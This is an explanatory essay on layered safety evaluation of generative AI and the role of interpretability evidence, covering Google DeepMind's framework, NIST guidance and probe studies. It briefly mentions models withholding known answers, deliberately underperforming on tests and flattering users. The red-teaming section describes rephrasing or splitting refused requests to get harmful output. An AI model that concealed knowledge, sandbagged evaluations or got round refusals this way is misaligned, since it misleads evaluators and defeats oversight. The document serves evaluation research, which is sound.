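# Layered Sociotechnical Evaluation of Generative AI and the Role of Evidence from Model Internals

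## Background: testing a generative model and looking inside it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are its most familiar form. It can also give bad medical advice or help a criminal write malicious code, so developers, regulators and academic researchers test it for risks of harm, which they call safety evaluation. Some frameworks sort these tests into layers by what they examine: the AI system, the people who use it, or society at large. Most tests record only a model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability, a separate branch of AI research, studies the computation in between. Whether and where its findings belong in a safety evaluation depends on how generative models work and what the usual tests can show.

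### From input to output

A generative model is a neural network, a very large set of arithmetic operations that turns one list of numbers into another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as layers of connected nodes and calls the strength of each connection a weight. To set the weights, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. After training, the weights usually stay fixed until the developer updates the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that people design the training procedure but don't decide what the model will learn from it. The model's design therefore does not reveal what it will do, so the finished model needs testing.

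Running the finished model is called inference. For a language model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of stages. (Engineers call these stages layers too; they have nothing to do with the layers of an evaluation.) In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each stage has two components. The attention component carries information from one position in the text to another, so that the numbers for "bank" can come to reflect a "river" earlier in the sentence. The other component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to what is already there. If h(n) stands for the numbers after stage n, the rule that Barez and colleagues give, leaving out a rescaling step, is:

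h(n) = h(n−1) + attention output(n) + MLP output(n)

After the last stage, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model assigns some probability to many answers to the same question, and a user normally sees one of them. Many image generators work differently, but they also have weights and intermediate numbers.

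Those intermediate numbers, written h in the rule above, are the activations. The weights stay the same for every request, but the model computes new activations for each input, and these are lost when the computation ends unless someone saves them. A measurement of activations therefore describes the model running on a particular input, so an evaluator has to choose inputs as carefully as for an ordinary test.

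### The model and the system around it

People rarely use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions in academic papers, standards and regulations, finds the boundary between model and system unclear in most of them, and proposes a clearer one. It defines a model as its trained parameters (mainly the weights) and the architecture that determines how to apply them, and a system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and whatever else the operator connects. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's text, is part of the system, as is a database from which the software fetches documents. Activations are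 part of neither, because they are temporary results of a calculation. A recital of the European Union's AI Act similarly states that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

The distinction between a model and the system built on it matters in court as well as in testing. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because components of the app had drawn out the obscene output, which a test of the model alone could easily have missed.

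Industry usage is looser. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and moved to "system cards" from GPT-4 onward; both report on a product's tests, risks and safeguards. Google DeepMind kept the name "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that document also describes product-level safety filters. Research usage varies too. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), the source of Google DeepMind's layered framework, uses "AI system" for a trained model, possibly with filters, that is ready to be integrated into a product, which roughly excludes the chat interface.

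### Ways of testing

Weidinger and colleagues define evaluation as the practice of measuring an AI system's performance or impact. It can be open-ended exploration, or it can be directed and follow fixed steps. In a directed evaluation, the evaluator picks a target, such as a particular risk, turns it into something measurable, measures it, and judges the result against a standard of what is fair or safe enough. Choosing the target and judging the result both involve value judgements.

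A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Leading models scored above 90 per cent on it when Bengio and colleagues wrote, so it no longer distinguished strong models from one another.

In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a model or system misbehave. A tester might ask a chatbot for malicious code and, if it refuses, rephrase the request or split it into innocent-looking steps. Both tactics still sometimes succeed, according to the same report. A successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that none exists, because another tester may find wording that works.

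A user study observes people as they work with a system. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers gave 1,298 participants ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the underlying condition and choose a course of action. They randomly assigned participants to use either a large language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they preferred. The models alone named relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the comparison group. On the course of action, the models alone scored 56.3 per cent and the participants using them scored less than 44.2 per cent. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may serve patients better, but the size of the drop still matters because neither the standard medical benchmarks nor simulated conversations with patients predicted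 it.

Researchers call a technology "sociotechnical" when it takes both people and machines to make it work as intended. Weidinger and colleagues apply this idea to generative AI, drawing on safety engineering. In an older approach, safety engineers checked how each component of an installation could fail and treated the combined checks as an assessment of the whole. This suited factories with hazardous materials and tightly constrained processes, but it suits software badly because people use software in ways its designers did not specify, and the interaction can cause harm even when every component works. In the medical study, for example, the chatbot passed its test alone, but the person and chatbot together did not. A sociotechnical evaluation therefore treats the technology, its users and the institutions around them as one system. The three layers of the Google DeepMind framework (capability,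 human interaction and systemic impact) follow from this view.

### Behavioural and internal evidence

Benchmarks and red teaming produce behavioural evidence, which means findings based only on a model's inputs and outputs. User studies add observations of people but don't examine the model's internals either. Internal evidence comes from the model's weights, activations or gradients. A gradient measures how the result would change if a given number inside the model changed slightly. Barez and colleagues give a general reason for wanting internal evidence. Two models can respond identically to every item of a test even though one uses a method that also works outside the test and the other uses a shortcut that doesn't.

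In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B, a model with public weights, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model's most likely answer by far was "BMW". In 1,000 sampled answers, it never gave "Volvo Buses", though it did give "Volvo". An evaluator relying on behavioural evidence would mark the question as failed.

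They then looked inside the model by running each candidate answer through it together with the question, saving the activations, and passing them to a probe. The probe was a small classifier trained on other questions to separate correct answers from incorrect ones using only the activations. For comparison, they also asked the model directly whether each candidate was correct and recorded the probability of the reply "True".

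| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For example, two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. Scoring answers by the model's probability of producing them orders three of the eight pairs correctly, asking the model directly orders five, and using the probe orders all eight. Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe beat the best behavioural score by 40 per cent on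 average, ranging from 14 per cent for a Llama model to 57 per cent for Gemma. All three models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters.

The evidence is not strong enough to conclude that the model "knew" the answer and failed to give it. The researchers had to supply "Volvo Buses" themselves before the probe could score it, so the result resembles recognition more than recall. The top score is below one half, so the probe ranked the candidates correctly but rated none of them as probably right. Both correct answers also repeat a word from the question, and one example cannot rule out that the probe ranked them first merely because of that repetition.

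Other work addresses the first of these doubts. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that applied a probe to activations from trials where the model had just chosen the wrong candidate. In one setting, the probe recovered the right answer in 73.9 per cent of those trials, 37 times the chance rate, so the information was present when the model erred. A probe shows only that the information can be extracted, not whether the model used it.

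Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, raise the harder objection that much of what seems hidden inside a model is already visible in its output probabilities. They gave a very small model 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid, and it answered "YES" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using only the difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" gave a score of 0.89. The model favoured "YES" more strongly for valid conclusions, so moving the cut-off point raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In a model of eight billion parameters, the probe's advantage shrank to less than 0.01.

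Shifting every score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged, so a misplaced cut-off does not explain the Volvo result, and Gekhman and colleagues did compare their probe with output probabilities. Another finding comes closer to explaining the result. When models wrote out their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Villuri and colleagues, who found this, list a control for such features among the steps that earlier studies of hidden knowledge left out. Evaluators who report internal evidence need to show what it adds to a careful reading of the outputs and their probabilities.

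Looking inside a model can matter a good deal when it fails a test of dangerous knowledge, because it may lack the knowledge or be withholding it, and the wrong answers can look the same. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, gave eight models questions with candidate answers and read from their internal states which candidate each model recognised as correct. The method identified the recognised answer with 0.70 to 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for facts the models had never learned. The signal stayed high when a model hid an answer, but fell to the level of an unknown fact after training had removed the knowledge.

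All of these readings concern a model on its own. In the medical study, the models did well alone, and the failure appeared once people took part. A probe could have helped to explain that failure only if the researchers had run the models on what those people actually typed. It is therefore an open question whether internal evidence can inform only the AI system layer or also the layers that cover its users and the society around them. It is also unclear why evaluation frameworks seldom call for such evidence.

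## Google DeepMind's three layers of evaluation

In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed evaluating each risk from generative AI at three layers. Capability evaluation tests the AI system and its technical components. Human interaction evaluation studies the people who use the system or see its output. Systemic impact evaluation examines the larger structures around them, such as a labour market, a hospital, the news media or the natural environment.

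### How the layers fit together

Each step outward adds context. A capability test can show that a model produces false statements, but not whether anyone will believe them. That depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in which application, which a study of users can show. Some effects are too small to detect in any single user, or arise only when very many people use the same system. If most writers relied on the same few models, for example, their work might grow more alike even though each was happy with the help, and only a study of the wider system would reveal this.

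Evaluators need not work through the layers in order, and no layer ranks above another. Economists can study a comparable technology to estimate effects on jobs before a developer has trained a model, and the developer can keep running benchmarks long after release. In their worked example, however, Weidinger and colleagues say that researchers can measure harm to society only after a system has been in use for some time. Evaluating systemic impact before release therefore means making forecasts and running small trials.

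The layers also blend into one another, and Weidinger and Isaac (2023) call them "a matter of degree" in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Google DeepMind's own summary of the work. For example, a red-teaming session that produces a list of harmful outputs is part of capability evaluation, but it becomes part of human interaction evaluation if the researchers record how much effort the tester needed, because this indicates how hard it would be for a malicious user to get such outputs. The outer layers also influence the inner ones. Developers adapt their models using ratings from human annotators, so the annotators' opinions and backgrounds affect what a model does.

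Weidinger and Isaac also give model developers the main responsibility for evaluating capability, application developers for human interaction, and governments and other outside bodies for systemic impact. The organisation that holds the model's weights is therefore mainly responsible for capability evaluation, the layer closest to them. No group is solely responsible for a layer, and a company that builds both the model and the application has both sets of duties.

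### The argument from safety engineering

The case for the two outer layers rests on system safety, the idea from safety engineering that a system can cause harm even when all its components work. Weidinger and colleagues take this idea mainly from a 2012 work by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Testing components one by one is enough only if every accident begins with a component failing, which is not true where people and software interact freely. Safety then depends on how they interact in a particular setting, so it cannot be inferred from component results alone.

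A toxic-language filter, for example, may pass when tested as a component because it blocks most abusive text. But such filters can remove a disproportionate amount of content from some social groups, and a product that includes one may then represent those groups badly. Breaking down the filter's test results by group would catch the problem, but testers would have to think about who was going to use the product to see the need for that.

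Good component results are therefore not enough to establish safety, though Weidinger and colleagues still call capability evaluation critical. Finding that a model lacks a capability is more conclusive than finding that it has one. If a model cannot produce working instructions for a weapon, no user can obtain them from it in any context, but if it can, the danger depends on safeguards, users and the other things a weapon requires.

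A model's weights and activations belong to one component of a larger system, so even a complete understanding of them could not establish that a chatbot is safe in a clinic or a school. A benchmark that records only outputs also tests just a component, so system safety gives no reason to prefer behavioural evidence to internal evidence within the capability layer.

Weidinger and colleagues recommend integrating the results from all three layers, but they provide no rule for doing so, for instance when a model does well on a benchmark and badly with users. An organisation that ran the three evaluations separately and reported each on its own would be repeating the component approach on a larger scale.

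### Misinformation at every layer

The longest worked example concerns misinformation, which Weidinger and colleagues define as the spread of false, inaccurate or misleading information, often without intent. In May 2023, for example, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. The evaluator first breaks this kind of risk into narrower concepts and then looks for a measurement of each, because no single number can measure the whole risk.

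At the capability layer, one such concept is factuality. Software can check a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts, and the TruthfulQA benchmark measures how often a model repeats falsehoods it learned from human writing. People can also check whether a source supports each statement, although the usual procedures do not assess the quality of the source. Credibility needs its own measurement because some false content, such as a video of a cat scuba diving, would mislead few people. Critics have found that automated scores of image realism match human judgement poorly. The last concept is societal relevance. A false picture of police violence just before an election can do more damage than a false picture of a landscape. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers and journalists draw up criteria for societal relevance, since it is hard to turn into a metric.

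Human interaction evaluation then tests whether the output deceives or persuades anyone. In several experiments that Weidinger and colleagues cite, AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. Other researchers measured whether reading AI-generated text changed people's views on policy. Studies of users can also uncover side effects of a safeguard. For example, when some items are labeled as fake, people may trust the unlabeled items more, which a test of labeling accuracy would not detect.

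The proposed measures of systemic impact are public trust in the media and the amount of synthetic content in circulation. One earlier study estimated how much fake news Americans encountered, using representative samples of what they read and watched on phones, computers and television. Weidinger and colleagues suggest extending this method to AI-generated content. Another study compared activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, between places with different access to a generative AI system. If people stop contributing to such sites, less human knowledge reaches the public web.

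The Pentagon picture shows why one layer would not have been enough. A realism score could have shown that the image generator made convincing pictures, but it would not have distinguished an explosion from an equally convincing landscape. An experiment could have shown that people believe pictures of explosions. For the market to fall, news outlets also had to repeat the story and traders had to react before anyone corrected it, and neither of these is a property of the model.

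### The methods and the place of model internals

Weidinger and colleagues name three groups of methods for each layer and discuss their weaknesses in an appendix.

| Layer | Method | What the evaluator does | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Human annotation | Asks people to judge outputs against set criteria | Annotators rarely represent the wider public |
| Capability | Benchmarking | Scores the system on a fixed task | Tasks are narrow, and training data may contain the answers |
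| Capability | Adversarial testing (red teaming) | Searches for inputs that produce harmful output | Testers find only what they have the skill and imagination to look for |
| Human interaction | Behavioural experiments | Varies one factor under controlled conditions | Results may not carry over to real use |
| Human interaction | User research | Studies people using a particular application | Results may not apply to other systems |
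| Human interaction | Passive monitoring | Analyses how people use a live system | It rarely isolates causes |
| Systemic impact | Staged release and pilot studies | Introduces the system in one setting and observes | Wide adoption may cancel or change the effects |
| Systemic impact | Impact assessments | Tracks indicators or interviews affected groups | Causes are hard to prove, and results may come too late |
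| Systemic impact | Forecasts and simulations | Estimates effects from expected abilities or similar technologies | Results depend heavily on assumptions |

None of the methods in the table requires looking at weights or activations, but the definition of the capability layer is broader than its methods. It covers the AI system and its "technical components", which a footnote lists as training data, architectures, classifiers, outputs and "the model itself, such as pre-training embeddings". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or an image inside a model. The same passage adds, citing two studies, that evaluators can assess the "learned associations" of a trained system.

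Both studies worked with embeddings. According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), the earlier one introduced the Word Embedding Association Test and found that embeddings learned from large collections of public text reproduced known human biases. Its model was a test from psychology in which people sort words faster when the pairing feels natural to them. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) explains how the later study carried the method over to images. The researcher feeds a trained model pictures of, say, flowers, insects, and pleasant and unpleasant things, saves the embeddings, and measures how close they are to one another. In simplified form, the calculation is:

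association(item) = average similarity to pleasant things − average similarity to unpleasant things

bias score = average association of flowers − average association of insects

Suppose flowers have an average similarity of 0.6 to pleasant things and 0.2 to unpleasant ones, while insects have 0.3 and 0.5. Subtracting the second number from the first gives an association of 0.4 for flowers and −0.2 for insects. The bias score is the difference between these associations, 0.6. The same calculation can measure bias involving social groups. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) used it to test whether a model places fashion closer to women and cars closer to men, with random reshuffling to check that the differences were not due to chance.

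These are measurements of internal evidence, since word embeddings of this kind are learned weights and an image's embedding consists of activations. A high score shows that the model has encoded an association, but showing that a system built on the model will treat people differently would require a test of outputs or users.

The framework's definition includes internal evidence, and Weidinger and colleagues cite two examples of it, but they leave these examples out when they discuss methods. The appendix on capability evaluation discusses outputs at length and, under red teaming, recommends looking for clusters in the training data. The misinformation example contains one apparent exception, FID, a common score of image realism that compares activations. These activations come from a separate image classifier that processes the finished pictures, so an evaluator can compute FID without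 access to the image generator's internals.

Interpretability is also missing from the discussion of responsibilities and limits. Weidinger and colleagues note that developers know their systems best and that outside testing of unreleased systems may need new infrastructure, but they don't mention inspecting weights. They concede that evaluation will always miss some harms, and propose monitoring systems after release, recording incidents, and giving affected people ways to complain. In the appendix they warn that even developers do not fully understand what their models can do and that benchmarks alone may leave abilities undetected, but they don't suggest looking for those abilities inside the model. When they advise evaluators to make results "interpretable", they are referring to how test scores are presented.

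### What the surveys found

Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed existing evaluations. They and the reviewers listed every one they knew of up to 10 October 2023. To qualify, a publication had to report results for a generative AI system and either contain a set of inputs with a metric or apply a method such as red teaming. The team then coded each evaluation by output type, risk type and layer.

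In Weidinger and Isaac's chart, 85.6 per cent of the evaluations belonged to the capability layer, 9.1 per cent to human interaction and 5.3 per cent to systemic impact. Three-quarters tested only text. The team found four evaluations of audio and none of video. Even risks with many evaluations were covered narrowly. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, for example, 17 per cent examined the association between occupations and two genders.

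The percentages are shares of publications, so a benchmark that developers run on every new model counts the same as a study that nobody repeats. The list also depended on which evaluations the team knew about. At the time, ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, so researchers had had little time to study its effects on society. Being on the list does not mean that an evaluation is valid. Weidinger and colleagues cite a critique of stereotype tests that counted harmless word pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", as evidence of stereotyping.

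The survey also did not record whether each evaluation used outputs or model internals, so the 85.6 per cent figure does not measure how rare internal evidence was. The only evidence on this is the authors' remark that capability evaluations focused on outputs and, to a lesser degree, on training data.

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) improved the method in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*. They searched academic databases and policy organisations' websites, read developers' technical documents, followed citations and invited submissions. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations and again found few that studied users or society, although these were more common for some risks, such as economic harm and loss of personal autonomy. Most of the team had worked on the first survey, so the result is not independent confirmation. The search ended on 15 December 2023, about two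 months after the first one, so it also adds little about later trends.

Weidinger and colleagues defined capability evaluation as covering a system and its components. Rauh and colleagues later changed this slightly, describing the evaluations with the least context as those that work "directly over model outputs". They still mention training data, classifiers and filters as things one could test, but not weights or activations.

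More recent work suggests the imbalance persists. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) reports that many questions about safety in real use still have no valid and reliable evaluation. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that most safety evaluations still test isolated prompts and responses without considering the user or the interface. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that evaluations with human participants often use the participants only as judges. Google, for example, asked experts whether its Gemini models had accurately answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This tested the answers, but not whether access to the model would enable a person to do more harm.

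In the largest recent survey on a related question, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published later, mostly by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 for nothing to 3 for a full account. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The survey chose outside sources because they contained an evaluation and developers' reports because they accompanied a model, which partly explains the gap.

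Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Meta, for instance, gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release in the sample. One person at a for-profit developer said that such evaluations are often run only if they help the product or the business, "or if regulation forces us".

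Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, so their study cannot be used to update the 2023 percentages. None of the other recent papers repeats the count by layer either. The evidence suggests that evaluation still concentrates on models, but the current size of the imbalance is unknown.

### Abilities and tendencies

Despite its name, Weidinger and colleagues' capability layer covers what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Their misinformation example includes tests of a model's "propensity" to make factual statements, and they count even energy use as a capability. Many safety questions concern propensities, such as whether a model flatters users or states falsehoods when it could have given the right answer. *Safe for Whom?* treats capabilities and propensities as separate objects of evaluation.

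This is consistent, because the target defines the layer, and an ability and a tendency can both belong to a model. But they need different evidence. To show that a model has an ability, an evaluator needs only some input that reliably brings it out. A tendency is an average over the inputs that the model receives:

rate of harmful output = sum over all inputs of (share of use with that input × chance of harmful output for that input)

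Suppose a model gives false answers to 0.1 per cent of neutral questions and 20 per cent of leading ones. If 5 per cent of users' questions are leading, about 1.1 per cent of the model's answers will be false. If half are leading, about 10 per cent will be false. The model is the same in both cases, but the share of leading questions depends on its users, so an evaluator who wants to know how often harm will occur needs information from the human interaction layer.

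Tendencies therefore fit the capability layer less well than abilities do. The layer's broad name can also mislead readers. If a developer tests only what a model can do and reports that it passed its capability evaluation, a reader could easily take this as a statement about how the model will behave. Reporting abilities and tendencies separately, along with the inputs used to measure each rate, would avoid this confusion without adding a fourth layer.

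### A scheme with two parts

A few months before the DeepMind framework appeared, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler, two-part division in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They developed it in workshops with experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society. The first part covers the base system, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application. Reuel and colleagues later used its seven categories for scoring. The second part covers people and society, with five broad categories such as trust, inequality and labour.

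The main difference is that Solaiman and colleagues have no separate layer for the individual user. They put users' overreliance on a chatbot's answers in the same part as the concentration of political power. The DeepMind scheme separates the two, since an experiment with a few hundred people can study overreliance but not the concentration of power. The schemes also sort some harms differently. Solaiman and colleagues assign the working conditions of data annotators to the base system because the work goes into building it, whereas Weidinger and colleagues assign harm to annotators to human interaction because annotators are people exposed to a model's output.

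The earlier scheme is more explicit about model internals. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish "extrinsic" tests of bias, which examine outputs, from "intrinsic" ones, which look for bias within the model's weights. Under privacy, they mention a technique for detecting when an image generator has memorised its training pictures. It uses the size of a correction that the generator calculates while producing an image and that ordinary users never see.

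Yet they say little about internal evidence. After naming intrinsic tests, they list examples for text that concern either the training data or the outputs, and they group comparisons of embeddings with the data examples. An evaluator following the scheme would learn that looking at the weights is an option, but not which test to run or what result should cause concern.

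## What NIST's risk framework and its three-level pilot ask for

The other well-known source of layered schemes is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurements and standards. The layers come from a NIST testing programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which is separate from the agency's main publication on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's guidance on the framework recommends methods for explaining a model, some of which use its internals, while ARIA tests applications only from the outside.

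### Functions and traits instead of layers

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It divides their work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, and applies across the other three. "Map" establishes what a system is for and what could go wrong, "measure" assesses those risks, and "manage" deals with them. Each function has numbered subcategories that describe outcomes the organisation should reach. NIST also says a trustworthy system should, among other things, be "valid and reliable", "explainable and interpretable", safe, secure and accountable, protect privacy, and control harmful bias.

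NIST's functions group work by the kind of task, while Google DeepMind's layers group evaluations by what they study. Testing a model's answers, watching people use a chatbot and estimating its effect on jobs would fall into three different DeepMind layers, but all three belong to NIST's Measure function. NIST shares the premise behind DeepMind's layers, calling AI systems "inherently socio-technical" and attributing risk to the interplay of technology, users and social setting, but it doesn't turn that premise into a sequence of evaluations.

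NIST's companion document for generative AI comes closer to a layered scheme. It was published in July 2024 under almost the same title as the main framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and is usually known by its subtitle as the Generative AI Profile. It distinguishes risks at the level of a model or system, of a particular application, and of the wider "ecosystem". A footnote also suggests grouping risks into technical failures, human misuse and harm to society.

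NIST uses these groups to classify risks and does not assign a type of evaluation to each. In the footnote, it lists "confabulation", its word for false content that a model states confidently, among the technical risks. DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, evaluated misinformation at all three layers.

### Two meanings of interpretability

NIST treats "explainable and interpretable" as one trait but distinguishes the two words. In an early draft, NIST (2021) connected explainability with how easily people can understand a model's operations, and interpretability with whether its output helps them make a meaningful decision. The 2023 framework keeps this distinction. Explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose.

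Suppose a bank's system flags a payment as suspicious. An explanation in NIST's sense would describe how the system reached that result, for example which details of the payment raised its score. An interpretation would tell the clerk what the flag means, for example that the payment resembles past fraud and someone should call the customer. The clerk can act on the interpretation without knowing anything about the system's weights.

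AI researchers use "interpretability" to mean the study of a model's internals, but NIST would class most of that work as explainability. When NIST recommends "interpretability" methods, an organisation could reasonably respond by checking whether users understand the output, without looking inside the model.

MEASURE 2.9, the outcome most relevant to internal evidence, calls for an organisation to explain, validate and document the model, and to interpret the system's output in its context, so that people can use and govern the system responsibly. It doesn't specify a method or how good an explanation must be.

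Under another outcome, MEASURE 1.1, organisations should document the risks and traits that they will not or cannot measure. NIST's *Measure*, part of the online Playbook that accompanies the framework, suggests that they also give their reasons. A developer following this advice could leave explainability unmeasured but would have to say so and explain why, for example by writing that current methods are too immature. The framework is voluntary, so a developer faces no penalty under it for documenting nothing.

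### Four actions out of 212

NIST's Generative AI Profile is more specific. It lists suggested actions under many of the framework's outcomes and tags each action with the risks it addresses, out of a list of twelve. Of the 212 actions, 58 come under "govern", 39 under "map", 72 under "measure" and 43 under "manage". Four of the 212 recommend methods for explaining or interpreting a model.

| Action | What NIST suggests | Tagged risks |
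|---|---|---|
| GV-4.1-001 (govern) | Set policies for improving risk measurement, and address a lack of explainability with documentation and techniques such as gradient-based attribution and analysis of embeddings | Confabulation |
| MS-2.9-001 (measure) | Apply explanation methods, including the same two, and document the results | Confabulation |
| MS-4.2-003 (measure) | Use interpretability and explainability methods to evaluate the system's decisions and verify that they match its intended purpose | Information integrity; harmful bias and homogenisation |
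| MG-3.2-001 (manage) | Apply explanation techniques to pre-trained models as part of continuous improvement | Harmful bias and homogenisation |

The claim that evaluation frameworks rarely ask for internal evidence therefore needs some qualification. NIST recommends methods that produce it and names them, which DeepMind's researchers did not do in their discussion of methods. But the four actions that recommend them make up less than 2 per cent of the total, while 11 actions mention red teaming and 36 mention provenance, which mostly means tracing where content or data came from.

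Such counts are a rough guide, because one action can take a day and another a year. Which actions to count is also debatable. The total would rise to six if it included one action that lists embeddings among the kinds of data that may contain hidden bias, and another that notes that access to the original model helps when comparing the influence of its weights with that of later fine-tuning. The actions emphasize provenance because the working group that advised NIST limited itself to governance, content provenance, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents, and NIST states that the actions mainly address these topics.

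The tags reflect a narrower view of what explanations are for. NIST tags both actions that name gradient-based attribution, under "govern" and "measure", only with confabulation. It says a model may invent reasoning or citations to support a wrong answer, which can lead people to trust it more. This is a good reason to want an explanation that doesn't depend on the model's own account, although NIST does not make this connection.

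None of the four actions is tagged for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, although NIST lists "explainable and interpretable" among the traits relevant to those risks. Dingeto's experiments on withheld knowledge suggest that internal evidence could be especially useful here. An organisation that chose its actions by risk tag would find no suggestion to use it.

Part of the reason is that NIST limited the profile to risks that already had evidence and set aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems. When the profile came out in July 2024, there was little evidence that models would deliberately underperform on a test. Its limited use for internal evidence therefore reflects its date as well as NIST's priorities.

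The broadest of the four actions, MS-4.2-003, is to verify that a system's decisions match its intended purpose. This could include checking whether a model that behaves well does so for the right reasons, which testing its outputs may not show. But NIST does not name a method for this action or describe what successful verification would look like.

### Which of the methods need access to the inside

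Some explanation methods require white-box access, meaning permission and the technical means to inspect a model's weights, activations or gradients. Others need only the model's inputs and outputs. NIST doesn't sort its methods this way, but the division follows from how the methods work.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of embeddings | Compares the lists of numbers that represent words or images inside the model | White-box |
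| Gradient-based attribution | Calculates how sensitive an answer's score is to each part of the input | White-box |
| Model compression | Makes a smaller version that is easier to study | Weights, or outputs if the smaller model learns by imitation |
| Surrogate model | Fits a simpler model to the original's inputs and outputs | Outputs |
| Occlusion or term reduction | Removes parts of the input and compares the answers | Outputs, preferably with probabilities |
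| Counterfactual prompts | Changes one detail of the input and compares the answers | Outputs |

Occlusion and gradient-based attribution address the same question, namely which parts of the input influenced the answer. Occlusion does it by experiment:

effect of a word = score of the answer with the word − score of the answer without it

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when someone asks whether a medicine is safe for a pregnant patient, and 0.90 when the evaluator deletes "pregnant". The effect of the word is −0.20, so including it makes the model's answer more cautious. An evaluator who cannot see the probabilities can estimate them by asking each version many times and counting the answers.

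Gradient-based attribution estimates the influence from inside the model. In one common version, the calculation is:

attribution of a word = sum over the numbers representing the word of (number × gradient of the answer's score for that number)

The gradient method covers every word in a single calculation, whereas occlusion needs a new run for each word. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and deleting a word is a large one, so the two methods can disagree. Neither shows whether an answer is true. A false statement about the medicine may depend on the same words a doctor would consider important, so these methods are weak tests for confabulation, the risk NIST links them to. A probe for correctness would address the problem more directly, but none of the four actions mentions probes.

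NIST also presents its methods as examples. An organisation could carry out MS-2.9-001 using only counterfactual prompts and occlusion, without examining the model's weights or activations. The same applies to the other three actions. The profile therefore encourages internal evidence but does not require it for any of its suggestions.

NIST looked mainly beyond model internals for better evidence. In an appendix, it warns that current testing before release may be inadequate, applied unsystematically or poorly matched to real use. For example, it objects to drawing conclusions from a model's success in exams designed for people. It proposes consulting affected groups, running field tests with users, and red teaming. All three address the gap between laboratory and real use, which looking inside a model cannot close. They help less with the separate problem of two models passing the same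 test by different internal methods.

### The ARIA pilot

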